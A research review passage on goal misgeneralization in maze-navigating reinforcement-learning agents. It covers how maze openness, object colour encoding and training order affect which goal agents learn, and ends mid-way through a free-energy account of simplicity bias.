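The walls of a maze can help a mouse recognize the maze, but they also limit where the mouse can walk. This affects how often a mouse heading for the corner comes across the cheese, and how much it loses by going the wrong way. No published experiment appears to have varied only the openness of the levels and measured which goal the agents learned, so most of this section is calculation and inference.

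### Measuring openness

The simplest measure is wall density, the share of cells that are walls. It is a poor guide to the number of routes, because the same number of walls can form long barriers or scattered pillars. Counting dead ends, meaning open cells with only one open neighbour, helps somewhat. Counting loops is more direct. If all the open cells are connected,

loops = pairs of neighbouring open cells − open cells + 1.

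In a maze without loops, exactly one route joins any two cells. The University of Illinois' *Maze Creation* describes how to add loops by giving each dead end a second exit. The extra connections can shorten the shortest route, but simple maze-solving methods that rely on the maze having no loops no longer work.

Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall whose two sides are already connected. The mazes therefore have no loops. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead gave each cell a 25 percent chance of being a wall, so their mazes average about 127 open cells, 176 pairs of neighbouring open cells and roughly 50 loops. Elliott and colleagues removed all the inner walls.

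| Work | Layout | Dead ends | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, Mini and colleagues | Kruskal mazes, 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 | Yes | 0 |
| *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* | Modified Procgen mazes, 5 × 5 | None | At least 1 |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Random walls, 13 × 13 | Some | About 50 |
| Elliott and colleagues | Empty room, 11 × 11 | None | 100 |

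In the empty room, 184,756 different shortest routes join two opposite corners.

### The decision square

In a Procgen maze, the mouse has only one shortest route to the cheese and one to the corner, so it chooses between them at a single cell, called the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and a mouse pursuing either goal reaches the cheese. Mazes without a decision square made up at most 48 percent of Mini and colleagues' sample.

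In an empty room, the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the top left corner can first conflict in any of several cells. Suppose the mouse starts at the bottom right of a 5 × 5 room and the cheese is in the third row from the top and the second column from the left. At first, moving up or left brings the mouse closer to both the cheese and the corner. The goals conflict only once the mouse is in the same row or column as the cheese. Moving up from a cell to the right of the cheese, or left from a cell below it, brings the mouse closer to the corner but farther from the cheese. There are five such cells, and the mouse's earlier moves determine which one it reaches first.

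If the cheese is to the right of the mouse instead, the goals can conflict from the first step. Even then, the mouse can turn towards the cheese from any cell, so no single step commits it to a branch.

An experimenter can test a mouse in a Kruskal maze by checking its most probable action at one cell, but in an empty room the choice is spread over many cells. Elliott and colleagues instead compared the policy's action probabilities with those of several idealized policies in all 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese position.

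### Finding the cheese on the way to the corner

Openness barely changes which levels count as distinguishing under the formal definition. With or without walls, a level is distinguishing if the mouse can reach the cheese and the cheese is not in the corner. In the empty 11 × 11 room, this is true of 14,400 of the 14,520 placements of mouse and cheese.

A mouse that heads for the corner may still come across the cheese on the way. If it reaches the cheese by a shortest route, it loses no reward, so training does not correct it. The openness of the layout affects how often this happens.

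Number the rows of the room from the top and the columns from the left. A mouse in row r and column c has the cheese on some shortest route to the top left corner if the cheese is neither below it nor to its right. The cheese must then be in a rectangle of r × c cells, not counting the mouse's own. Adding this up over all 121 starting cells gives

(1 + 2 + … + 11)² − 121 = 66² − 121 = 4,235 placements.

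That is about 29 percent of the 14,520 placements. For an n × n room, the share is (n + 3) / (4(n + 1)), which approaches a quarter as the room grows.

The mouse collects the cheese in all of these placements only if it chooses a route through the cheese. A mouse that ignores the cheese follows one shortest route, so it crosses an average of 10 of the other 120 cells and finds the cheese in 8.3 percent of placements, whichever shortest routes it takes. Elliott and colleagues observed both kinds of corner-seeker as stages in training.

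In a maze without loops, the mouse has only one route to the corner, so the two kinds of corner-seeker do equally well. The chance of finding the cheese is the number of cells on that route divided by the number of open cells, leaving out the mouse's own cell in both counts. Here is a small example, where C is the corner, M is the mouse and # is a wall:

```
C # . . .
. # # # .
. . . . .
. # . # #
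. # . . M
```

The maze has 17 open cells and no loops. The mouse reaches the corner in eight steps by going two left, two up, two left and two up. Eight of the 16 possible cheese positions are on this route, so a corner-seeker finds the cheese half the time. Six others are in the branch that leads right from the central cell, and the central cell is their decision square. The last two are at the bottom left, and their decision square is the left end of the middle row.

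Without the walls, all 24 possible cheese positions would be on some shortest route, because the mouse starts in the opposite corner. A corner-seeker that chose its route to suit would always get the cheese. One that ignored the cheese would cross eight of the 24 positions, or a third. The results are different if the mouse can start anywhere:

| Start | Maze, either corner-seeker | Empty room, route chosen to pass through cheese | Empty room, cheese ignored |
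|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite corner | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| Any open cell | 32% | 33% | 17% |

Removing the walls therefore makes the simplest version of the proxy less rewarding, because the mouse takes a shorter path through a room with more open cells and is less likely to come across the cheese. It also lets the mouse earn more while still going to the corner, by taking the cheese whenever that adds no steps. In an empty room, this would remove the whole penalty for pursuing the proxy when the mouse starts opposite the target corner, as it does in Procgen's mazes. Training might then settle on a mouse that collects nearby cheese on its way to the corner, but this is a hypothesis, since the calculation covers only what each policy would earn.

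The calculation also means that a mouse whose test result in the 11 × 11 room improves from 8 to 29 percent may still be heading for the corner every time. Making the cheese invisible would give a baseline only for a mouse that ignores it. *Colour versus Shape* used an invisible object to measure how often an agent reached an object by accident in its mazes without dead ends. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object first about 20 percent of the time, so the study counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it chose that object in 80 percent of runs.

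### Wrong turns and lucky finds

Walls could also make a wrong turn add more steps. If the cheese is in the middle of the top row of the small maze, the direct route takes 10 steps, but a mouse that visits the corner first needs 18, because it walks four steps from the decision square to the corner and four back. In an empty room, the direct route takes six steps. Visiting the corner first by way of the left-hand wall takes 10, and a mouse that walks to the corner along the top row reaches the cheese on the way, without delay.

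How much eight extra steps reduce the return depends on the discount factor. The reduction is 0.8 percent with γ = 0.999 and 15 percent with γ = 0.98, one of the values that Elliott and colleagues used. A mouse that stays in the corner until time runs out gets nothing in either layout. Walls therefore strengthen the training signal against the proxy mainly when the mouse eventually goes looking for the cheese, or when the longer route takes it past the time limit.

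Walls may also make the cheese harder to find by chance, which would weaken the signal by giving training fewer successes to reinforce. To see the size of the effect, suppose a mouse picks each of the four directions with equal probability and stays where it is when it hits a wall. In a maze without loops, the average time it takes to get through a passage for the first time is four times the number of cells behind it. For the route from M to C, this gives

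4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 11 + 12 + 15 + 16) = 256 steps.

In the empty 5 × 5 room, the average is about 107 steps, even though the shortest route is also eight steps and the room has more cells. The maze's side branches account for much of the difference. *Colour versus Shape* measured an average of 96 steps for a random agent in its 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, compared with 4 for a trained one. That task was easier because reaching either of two objects ended the episode.

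A mouse that has learned to go to the corner no longer wanders at random, but walls could still keep it from finding the cheese. In the small maze, it would have to turn right at the central cell and continue for up to six steps before getting any reward. In an empty room, a small variation in its route to the corner can take it across the cheese.

The two effects oppose each other, since walls make the mouse lose more reward when it misses the cheese but also make it less likely to find the cheese. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the training settings. Delay reduces the return more when the discount factor is lower, while a larger entropy bonus makes the mouse explore more side branches.

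### Comparing the existing experiments

Agents have learned to head for the corner in Kruskal mazes, in mazes with random walls and, at least for part of training, in an empty room. Corner-seeking therefore doesn't require a maze with only one route between any two points. These results don't show whether openness makes corner-seeking more or less likely, because the experiments also differ in other ways.

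The closest comparison is between the studies by Abdel Sadek and colleagues and by Elliott and colleagues, which used nearly the same network and the same kind of grid input. In the mazes with random walls, agents mostly avoided the failure once about 10 percent of training levels had randomly placed cheese. In the empty room, agents spent long periods of training heading for the corner even when at least 40 percent of goals were uniformly placed. This suggests that open rooms favour the proxy, but the comparison may not be enough to establish it.

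However, the first result describes agents at the end of training, and the second describes a stage that many agents later left. The training algorithms also differed. Elliott and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, without a critic. They set γ between 0.97 and 0.99, which discounted delayed rewards much more heavily than in the maze experiments. Any of these differences could affect how long an agent keeps heading for the corner.

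Comparing the random-wall mazes with Procgen's is harder still, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed more than the wall generator. They also fixed the size of the maze, let the mouse start in any open cell, and used grids instead of pictures as input. In the small maze above, the choice of starting cell alone changes a corner-seeker's success rate from 50 to 32 percent.

*Colour versus Shape* provides some evidence about skill. Its agents took about 40 minutes of computing time to train, compared with 40 hours in the original mazes, mainly because they needed less experience. The researchers removed the dead ends, but they also cut the maze to 5 × 5 cells and redrew the objects, so the shorter training time cannot be attributed to openness. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. Dead ends are therefore not necessary for that preference,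 though the preference concerns the goal's appearance rather than its location.

The Procgen game Chaser already has a way to vary openness more cleanly. It generates a maze with Kruskal's algorithm, then removes walls until there are no dead ends. An experimenter could use this method to make two versions of each maze and train agents on them with identical cheese positions, starting cells and settings. Removing walls would still shorten some routes and add open cells. Rearranging a fixed number of walls instead would change the number of loops while keeping the density constant, and the experimenter could then select pairs of mazes in which the cheese and the corner were equally far from the mouse.

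## What the goal looks like and the order in which goals are trained

In most of the experiments so far, the proxy was a place, a direction or a second object. It can also be a feature of the goal's own appearance. If the rewarded object in every training maze is a yellow line, an agent can earn the full reward by going to anything yellow or to anything line-shaped. Adding mazes or moving the line doesn't change this. Langosco and colleagues call this observation ambiguity. It was the basis of their forced-choice test, in which an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of 102 trials.

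The reward was consistent with both collecting lines and collecting yellow things, so whether the agent was wrong depends on what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues count the choice as goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

### Objects in three colour channels

To find out why the agent chose the gem, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first found that, in the original test, the line or the gem was often missing from the image the agent received. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels, which leaves a cell of the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. The agent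 may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line, so the 89 percent may overstate its preference for yellow.

In the study's own 5 × 5 mazes, with objects redrawn in pure colours, both shapes were always visible. Most of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the original result did not depend on the line disappearing from view. Several agents had no preference but still navigated competently.

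When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. This result is harder to explain by a preference for colour, because neither line is yellow and an agent that was simply pursuing yellow should have chosen the gem in both cases.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from the way a computer stores colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

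| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent needs only the red or the green channel to find the yellow line. If it relies on the green channel, it cannot see a red line and goes to the gem, but a green line looks exactly like the yellow line it trained on. An agent that relies on the red channel should show the opposite pattern. The apparent choice between colour and shape then depends mostly on which channel the agent happened to learn to use.

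Few of the first 100 agents chose the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the cause was the textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels, so they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines were then much more alike. When given a red line and a green line together, the agents split roughly evenly between them, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

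If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). This relationship is fairly strong, but other influences are possible. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

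Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background. They expected no misgeneralization, because such a line is visible in only one channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. The agents also chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80 percent of runs, more often than they would have if they had merely ignored the other line. They may have been avoiding green and blue objects, perhaps because these resembled walls. If so, the green component of the yellow line could have led some of them to avoid it, but this is a guess.

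In Cheese on a Dish, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues modelled on the yellow-line maze, adding input channels for the dish made agents more likely to pursue it. How a designer encodes an object for the network can therefore change which goal an agent learns, even when a person would see no difference in the level.

### Same training, different goal

The seed determines a network's starting weights and the training levels it receives. In CoinRun, agents trained with different seeds mostly learned to run right. In the yellow-line maze, agents trained with different seeds sometimes developed opposite preferences, even though they reached the training goal equally well. This is probably because the red and green channels are about equally easy to use, so small differences early in training can determine which one an agent relies on.

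To look for rare outcomes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and had each agent choose between the objects in 11 pairs. Exactly one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines occupied a single channel. Someone who trained only ten agents would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing a one-in-512 case like the first.

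### Twelve goals and 298 agents

The yellow-line experiments concern one training goal and a few alternatives. Brown and Young trained agents on many goals, sometimes one after another, and tried to predict each agent's preferences from its training history.

The mazes were 8 × 8, and each cell had a 20 percent chance of being a wall. Mazes with closed-off cells were discarded. The agent and the goal started in random open cells, so the goal's position could not serve as a proxy. The agent saw the maze as a 128 × 128 pixel image in which each cell was 16 pixels wide. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Every other step earned −0.1, so ten wasted steps cancelled out the reward for reaching the goal.

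The goals were 12 objects, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue second goals because blue, like red, occupies a single colour channel, so the results for blue should mirror those for red.

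This produced 12 agents with one training stage and 96 with two. Another 190 trained with distractors, bringing the total to 298. Distractors are objects that give no reward, and they could also be green.

Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which added green objects and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The 298 agents played about 8.2 million test episodes in total.

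### Do the preferences make sense together?

No training maze contained two rewarded objects, so training did not require an agent's choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred a red cross to a blue ring, the ring to a black plus, and the plus to the red cross.

Brown and Young checked for consistency by giving each object a single score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. Under this system, the chance that an agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

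P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Suppose that A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C. The agent should then choose A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C just as often, and A over C 88 percent of the time. If it usually chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores could fit its choices.

For each agent, the two researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, they were right for 89.73 percent of pairs. So 24 scores summarize most of what an agent does across 276 pairs, including pairs of objects that it never saw in training.

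Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between them was "often inexplicable". They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues in a given case. This finding and Brown and Young's tidier one can both be true, because Brown and Young's scores are averages over 100 mazes. An agent that takes the cross in 60 of them might do so for reasons the average doesn't show, such as which object was nearer.

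### Shape usually outweighs colour

To compare individual features, Brown and Young averaged an agent's scores over all objects with a given feature. An agent's score for "red", for example, is its average score for red objects of every shape.

Among agents trained on a single goal, shape generally influenced later choices more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents trained on black goals later preferred the goal's shape to its colour.

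The pattern has exceptions. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects strongly but diamonds only weakly. Training on one feature could also raise or lower an agent's preference for a different one, an effect Brown and Young call feature confusion.

This result seems to contradict the yellow-line experiments, where most agents chose the object of the right colour. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the inductive bias of convolutional networks. Their sources for this include *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which concerns networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

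Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, dispute that explanation. They placed a reinforcement learning agent that used a convolutional network in a simulated room containing two objects. They gave it a one-word instruction and rewarded it for bumping into the right object. One invented word, "dax", always meant a black pencil. In the test, they gave the agent the word "dax" and made it choose between, say, a blue pencil and a black fork.

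The agent's choice depended on the other words it had learned. After training on eight colour words and no shape words, it strongly favoured the object of the same colour, and it still favoured colour after training on eight words of each kind. It clearly favoured shape only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because the pixel values contain it directly. They attribute the shape bias of ImageNet networks to the photographs' labels, which name far more shapes than colours.

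A preference for colour also appears outside reinforcement learning. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of image classifier on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. When tested on figures where these cues disagreed, all three types relied overwhelmingly on colour, and the preference held across ten random starting points. One type was convolutional, so convolution alone does not make a network prefer shape.

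Hill and colleagues' results show that training can reverse the preference, but they do not explain why the two sets of maze experiments differ, because in both sets an agent with one training goal saw exactly one rewarded colour and one rewarded shape. Poor visibility cannot explain the difference either, at least for the simplified yellow-line maze, where each cell was about 13 pixels wide.

Other differences between the experiments could matter. Yellow occupies two colour channels, so an agent could learn to find it through either one, while Brown and Young's red and blue each occupy only one. Their agents also had to tell objects apart from black walls, and their network had three convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the networks of Langosco and colleagues. The shapes differed too. A cross may be easier for a network to recognize than a diagonal line, and Brown and Young's agents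 preferred red to a diamond. No published experiment appears to have changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't safe to generalize that agents prefer colour or that they prefer shape.

### What remains of the first goal

Brown and Young found that an agent often does not forget its first goal when it trains on a second. They trained one agent on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. The second stage gave it no reason to value blue objects or diamonds, but it still strongly preferred both, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross.

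The same effect appeared across all the two-stage agents. Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents trained the same way except that another feature replaced that one. The first group scored the feature much higher, even though the second goal lacked it. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

When the two goals share a feature, training on the first can also interfere with learning about the second. One agent was trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start.

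The training curves suggest why. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but it sometimes did not drop at all when the new goal had a familiar feature. An agent that already goes to red objects will find the red cross without learning what a cross is, so the reward does little to change its behavior.

If two goals share a feature, swapping the order in which they are trained can substantially change what the agent ends up valuing. The cross, for instance, often had much less influence when it appeared in the second goal than when it appeared in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

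Studies of networks' internal representations suggest a similar lasting effect. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks trained to compute several features represent some more strongly than others, depending partly on which they learned first. The imbalance remains even after they have learned every feature. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that teaching the harder feature first narrows the gap but does not remove it. These studies measured networks' internal activity, not agents' goals, so they support Brown and Young's result only indirectly.

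### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a mathematical model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

Each object has a list φ of ten entries, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The ten changing numbers, or latent variables, form a list w. The agent's value for an object is

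v = φ · Sw

where S is a fixed table of numbers, the saliency matrix, which is the same for every agent. It determines how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. In the simplest case, with no such side effects, an object's value is just the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.

The values determine the agent's choices. When objects a and b are both present, the model gives the probability of reaching a as

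P(a) = e^(vₐ) / (e^(vₐ) + e^(v_b) + 1).

The 1 in the denominator represents reaching neither object. When only the training goal is present, the agent reaches it with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

Simulated training increases the quantity

J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when success and failure are equally likely. The entropy term keeps p below 1, so τ represents how imperfectly agents pursue their training goals.

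The direction of learning follows from the chain rule, which multiplies three derivatives:

- Changing p changes J at the rate 1 + τ log((1 − p) / p). Since (1 − p) / p equals e^(−v), this simplifies to 1 − τv.
- Changing v changes p at the rate p(1 − p).
- Changing w changes v in the direction Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped.

The full gradient is therefore (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ. Learning stops when the goal's value v reaches the target 1/τ, because the gradient is then zero.

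All the changes to w lie in the single direction Sᵀφ, so the final result has a simple form. If the goal has value v₀ at the start of a stage, training to convergence changes the value of any other object φ′ by

(1/τ − v₀) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The first factor is how far the goal's value still has to rise. The fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal, with the matrix SSᵀ weighting each feature by its strength.

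Suppose every shape has a strength of 4, every colour has a strength of 1, all values start at zero, and the target value is 5. An agent trains on a red cross, whose value must rise by 5. The two features share that rise in proportion to their strengths, so the cross shape gains 4 and red gains 1. A blue cross, which shares only the goal's shape, is now worth 4, and a red ring is worth 1.

The agent then trains on a black cross. The shape already provides a value of 4, so only 1 remains to be learned. Four fifths of that goes to the shape and one fifth to the colour:

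| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross | If trained only on the black cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The table reproduces the main observations. Red keeps its value because the second stage never updates it. The shared shape grows stronger, and black gains only a fifth as much as it would have without the first stage.

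It also implies that after the second stage, in mazes with both objects, an agent that reached one of them would choose the red cross, its old goal, about 69 percent of the time. The red cross is worth 5.8 at that point and the black cross 5, although the latest training rewarded only the black cross.

If the second goal had been a red ring instead, the shared feature would have been the weak one. Red would have provided a value of only 1, leaving 4 to learn, and the ring would have gained 3.2 points, compared with 4 when trained alone. In the model, a strong shared feature therefore blocks new learning much more than a weak one does.

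Brown and Young compare this to the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn to associate signals with outcomes. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this blocking.

### Distractors in the model

A distractor can make a proxy less successful during training. If a red cross earns reward and a red ring does not, an agent that goes to the nearest red object will waste steps.

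The model represents this by adding the distractor to the possible outcomes. The goal's features then gain value in proportion to 1 − p, the chance of missing the goal, and the distractor's features lose value in proportion to the chance of choosing the distractor. For a shared feature, such as red, the two effects partly cancel, leaving a gain proportional to the chance that the agent reaches neither object.

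At the start of the worked example, all three outcomes are equally likely. The cross shape gains value four times as fast as red without a distractor, and eight times as fast with a red ring as the distractor. Red still gains some value because going to red objects is better than reaching nothing.

The model simplifies the task here. In the real mazes, touching a distractor doesn't affect the reward, and the agent can still go on to the goal. The distractor only delays the agent, by an amount that depends on where the objects are.

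### Fitting the model to the agents

Brown and Young estimated the feature strengths by fitting 57 numbers to the test results of all 298 agents together: 55 entries in S, the value of τ, and a common starting value for the latent variables. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. These values agree with the general advantage of shape, but also with the red-diamond agent's preference for red, since red is stronger than the diamond.

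The fitted numbers can also be checked against the agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross. If both stages ran to convergence, the formula gives the cross shape a final value of about 0.28, compared with 1.63 after training on the red cross alone. Red ends at 1.15 instead of −0.19. Both differences are in the direction that Brown and Young observed, though their fit included data from this agent.

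Tests on training sequences left out of the fit are harder. The table gives the average error of the predicted probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Method | Sequences left out at random | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
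| Same model, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column has the most impressive results. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with a single training stage, yet its error for two-stage agents was about half that of random guessing. The poor results for the last stage alone confirm that earlier training matters.

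In 87.71 percent of clear-cut pairs in the full dataset, the model correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. That figure fell to 79.03 percent when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The lower figure better measures how well the model predicts preferences between two goals, because the higher one also reflects how often agents reach anything.

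The evidence that order matters is weaker. The order-blind version is given every goal an agent trained on, but not which came first, and its error on sequences left out at random is only about 1 percent higher than the full model's. On clear-cut pairs, it was right 87.10 percent of the time. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet describe that effect fully.

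The choice of training sequences probably contributes to this. Of the 108 agents without distractors, 12 had only one training stage, 8 trained on the same object twice, and 48 trained on two goals with nothing in common. Only the remaining 40 trained on two goals that shared exactly one feature, the case in which order made a clear difference. A dataset with more such pairs would be a stricter test of how the model accounts for order.

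Brown and Young also measured how much the full model could improve. Its error was 0.151. On the same data, fitting separate colour and shape values directly to each agent's test results gave an error of 0.125, and fitting a separate value to every object gave 0.092. Some of the gap between 0.125 and 0.092 may come from agents that value particular combinations, such as a red cross, more than the sum of their values for red and cross. However, a version of the model with interactions between features did worse, with an error of 0.161.

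The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence. They argue that the many similar sequences partly substitute for repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but less convincing for individual comparisons, such as red-cross versus red-diamond agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw preferences reverse when only the seed changed, so either agent might have turned out differently with another seed.

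The experiments also cover only one network design and one training algorithm, with at most two stages of training. Changing any of these, or the colour of the walls, could change the fitted strengths. Brown and Young expect the method to work for other networks, but an experimenter would have to measure the strengths again before predicting which features an agent will pursue.

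## Why a simple proxy can be learned first

Brown and Young's model takes the ease of learning each colour or shape as a measured quantity and does not explain it. The ease of learning a location also needs explaining. In Cheese in the Corner, mice went to the corner even when some training levels penalized doing so, which suggests that the corner was easier to learn than the cheese. Researchers have offered informal explanations for this since 2022, and Elliott and colleagues gave a mathematical one in 2026.

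### Simpler features or more frequent success

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal. Their argument has three premises:

1. The proxy and the true goal earn nearly the same reward in training.
2. When several behaviours earn similar rewards, training tends to find the one that is easiest to learn.
3. The proxy is easier to learn, because it relies on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often.

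Level design determines whether the first premise holds. Most of the evidence for the second comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes studies in which networks trained by gradient descent fitted simpler functions earlier in training. It also notes that a bias towards simplicity could help a designer if the intended behaviour is the simplest one that fits the training data.

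Langosco and colleagues illustrate the third premise with Keys and Chests, where collecting keys is a "less sparse" goal than opening chests. The mouse must collect a key before opening each chest, so it never opens more chests than it has collected keys. They compare this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

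But the mouse gets no reward for picking up a key, so frequent success at the proxy can reinforce it only indirectly. This may happen through the critic. If the critic learns that holding a key makes a reward likely, picking one up raises the predicted return, and training reinforces the pickup immediately. This is conjecture, since the team did not measure the critic's response to keys. The frequency argument also explains little in Maze, where the mouse reaches the corner or the cheese at most once per episode.

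### What "simple" might mean

The simplicity argument can explain any outcome unless "simple" is defined independently, because whichever goal the agent learned can be called the simpler one. Intuition about which goal is simpler is unreliable. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a few training levels was enough to displace a proxy that looks much simpler than the true goal.

An online post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that a search is more likely to find behaviours that take fewer parameters to encode. Going to the end of the level should take fewer than picking up the coin and then going to the end. More networks produce a behaviour that constrains fewer parameters, because the rest are free to vary. In a space of three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to run into the surface.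 The post presents this as an intuition and has no experiments of its own.

It also describes an agent that earns reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. Early in training the agent chopped regardless of how many trees remained, and later it learned to chop only when there were more than six. The agent learned the simpler behaviour first, although in this case that behaviour also earned less reward.

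A difficulty with this account, noted in a footnote to the post, is that networks encode policies rather than goals. The goal "go to the corner" is simple, but in a maze with dead ends the network still has to find the way there. The post assumes that simple goals generally have simple policies. One commenter suggests that the order in which a network learns things could matter more than how many networks produce each behaviour, because a behaviour that many networks produce may still be hard to reach from where training starts.

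### The local learning coefficient

Elliott and colleagues, who posted their paper in January 2026 and later revised it, replace the parameter count with a quantity that has an exact definition. Take a network whose regret is at a local minimum, so that small changes to its parameters don't reduce it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose regret is less than ε above that minimum. Leaving out logarithmic factors, for small ε

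V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby settings work about equally well, which is the sense in which the solution is simple.

If the regret near the minimum is w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ² and the network's other parameters have no effect, then λ = k/2, half the number of parameters that affect the regret. In real networks, a parameter can affect the regret only in combination with others, and λ accounts for this, unlike a simple count.

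To estimate λ, the team repeatedly adjusts a trained network's parameters slightly to reduce regret, adds random noise to them, and pulls them back towards their original values. They then multiply the average rise in regret by a constant (1,000 in the revised version), so an average rise of 0.126 gives an estimated complexity of 126.

This definition applies to the policy as the network stores it, so it avoids the confusion between goals and policies. However, an experimenter cannot calculate the coefficient from a level generator, and has to train a network that pursues the proxy before measuring how complex the proxy is.

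### Trading regret against complexity

The theory concerns an idealized Bayesian learner. Instead of adjusting one network, this learner assigns a weight to every possible setting of the parameters and updates all the weights as episodes come in. After n episodes, the weight of a setting w is proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−n × Gₙ(w)),

where Gₙ(w) estimates the regret of w from those episodes. Other policies may have produced the episodes, so the estimate counts an episode more heavily if w would have been more likely to produce it.

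Now consider all the settings near one solution, with regret G and complexity λ. Each carries a factor of about e^(−nG) because of that regret. Among them, only settings whose extra regret is below roughly 1/n keep much of their weight, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The total weight is therefore about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

F ≈ nG + λ log n.

The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy, which combines a regret term and a complexity term. The regret term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. The learner can therefore favour a simple policy with high regret at first and switch to a more complex policy with lower regret later.

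The change comes at the number of episodes n* where the two free energies are equal:

n* × (regret gap) = (complexity gap) × log n*

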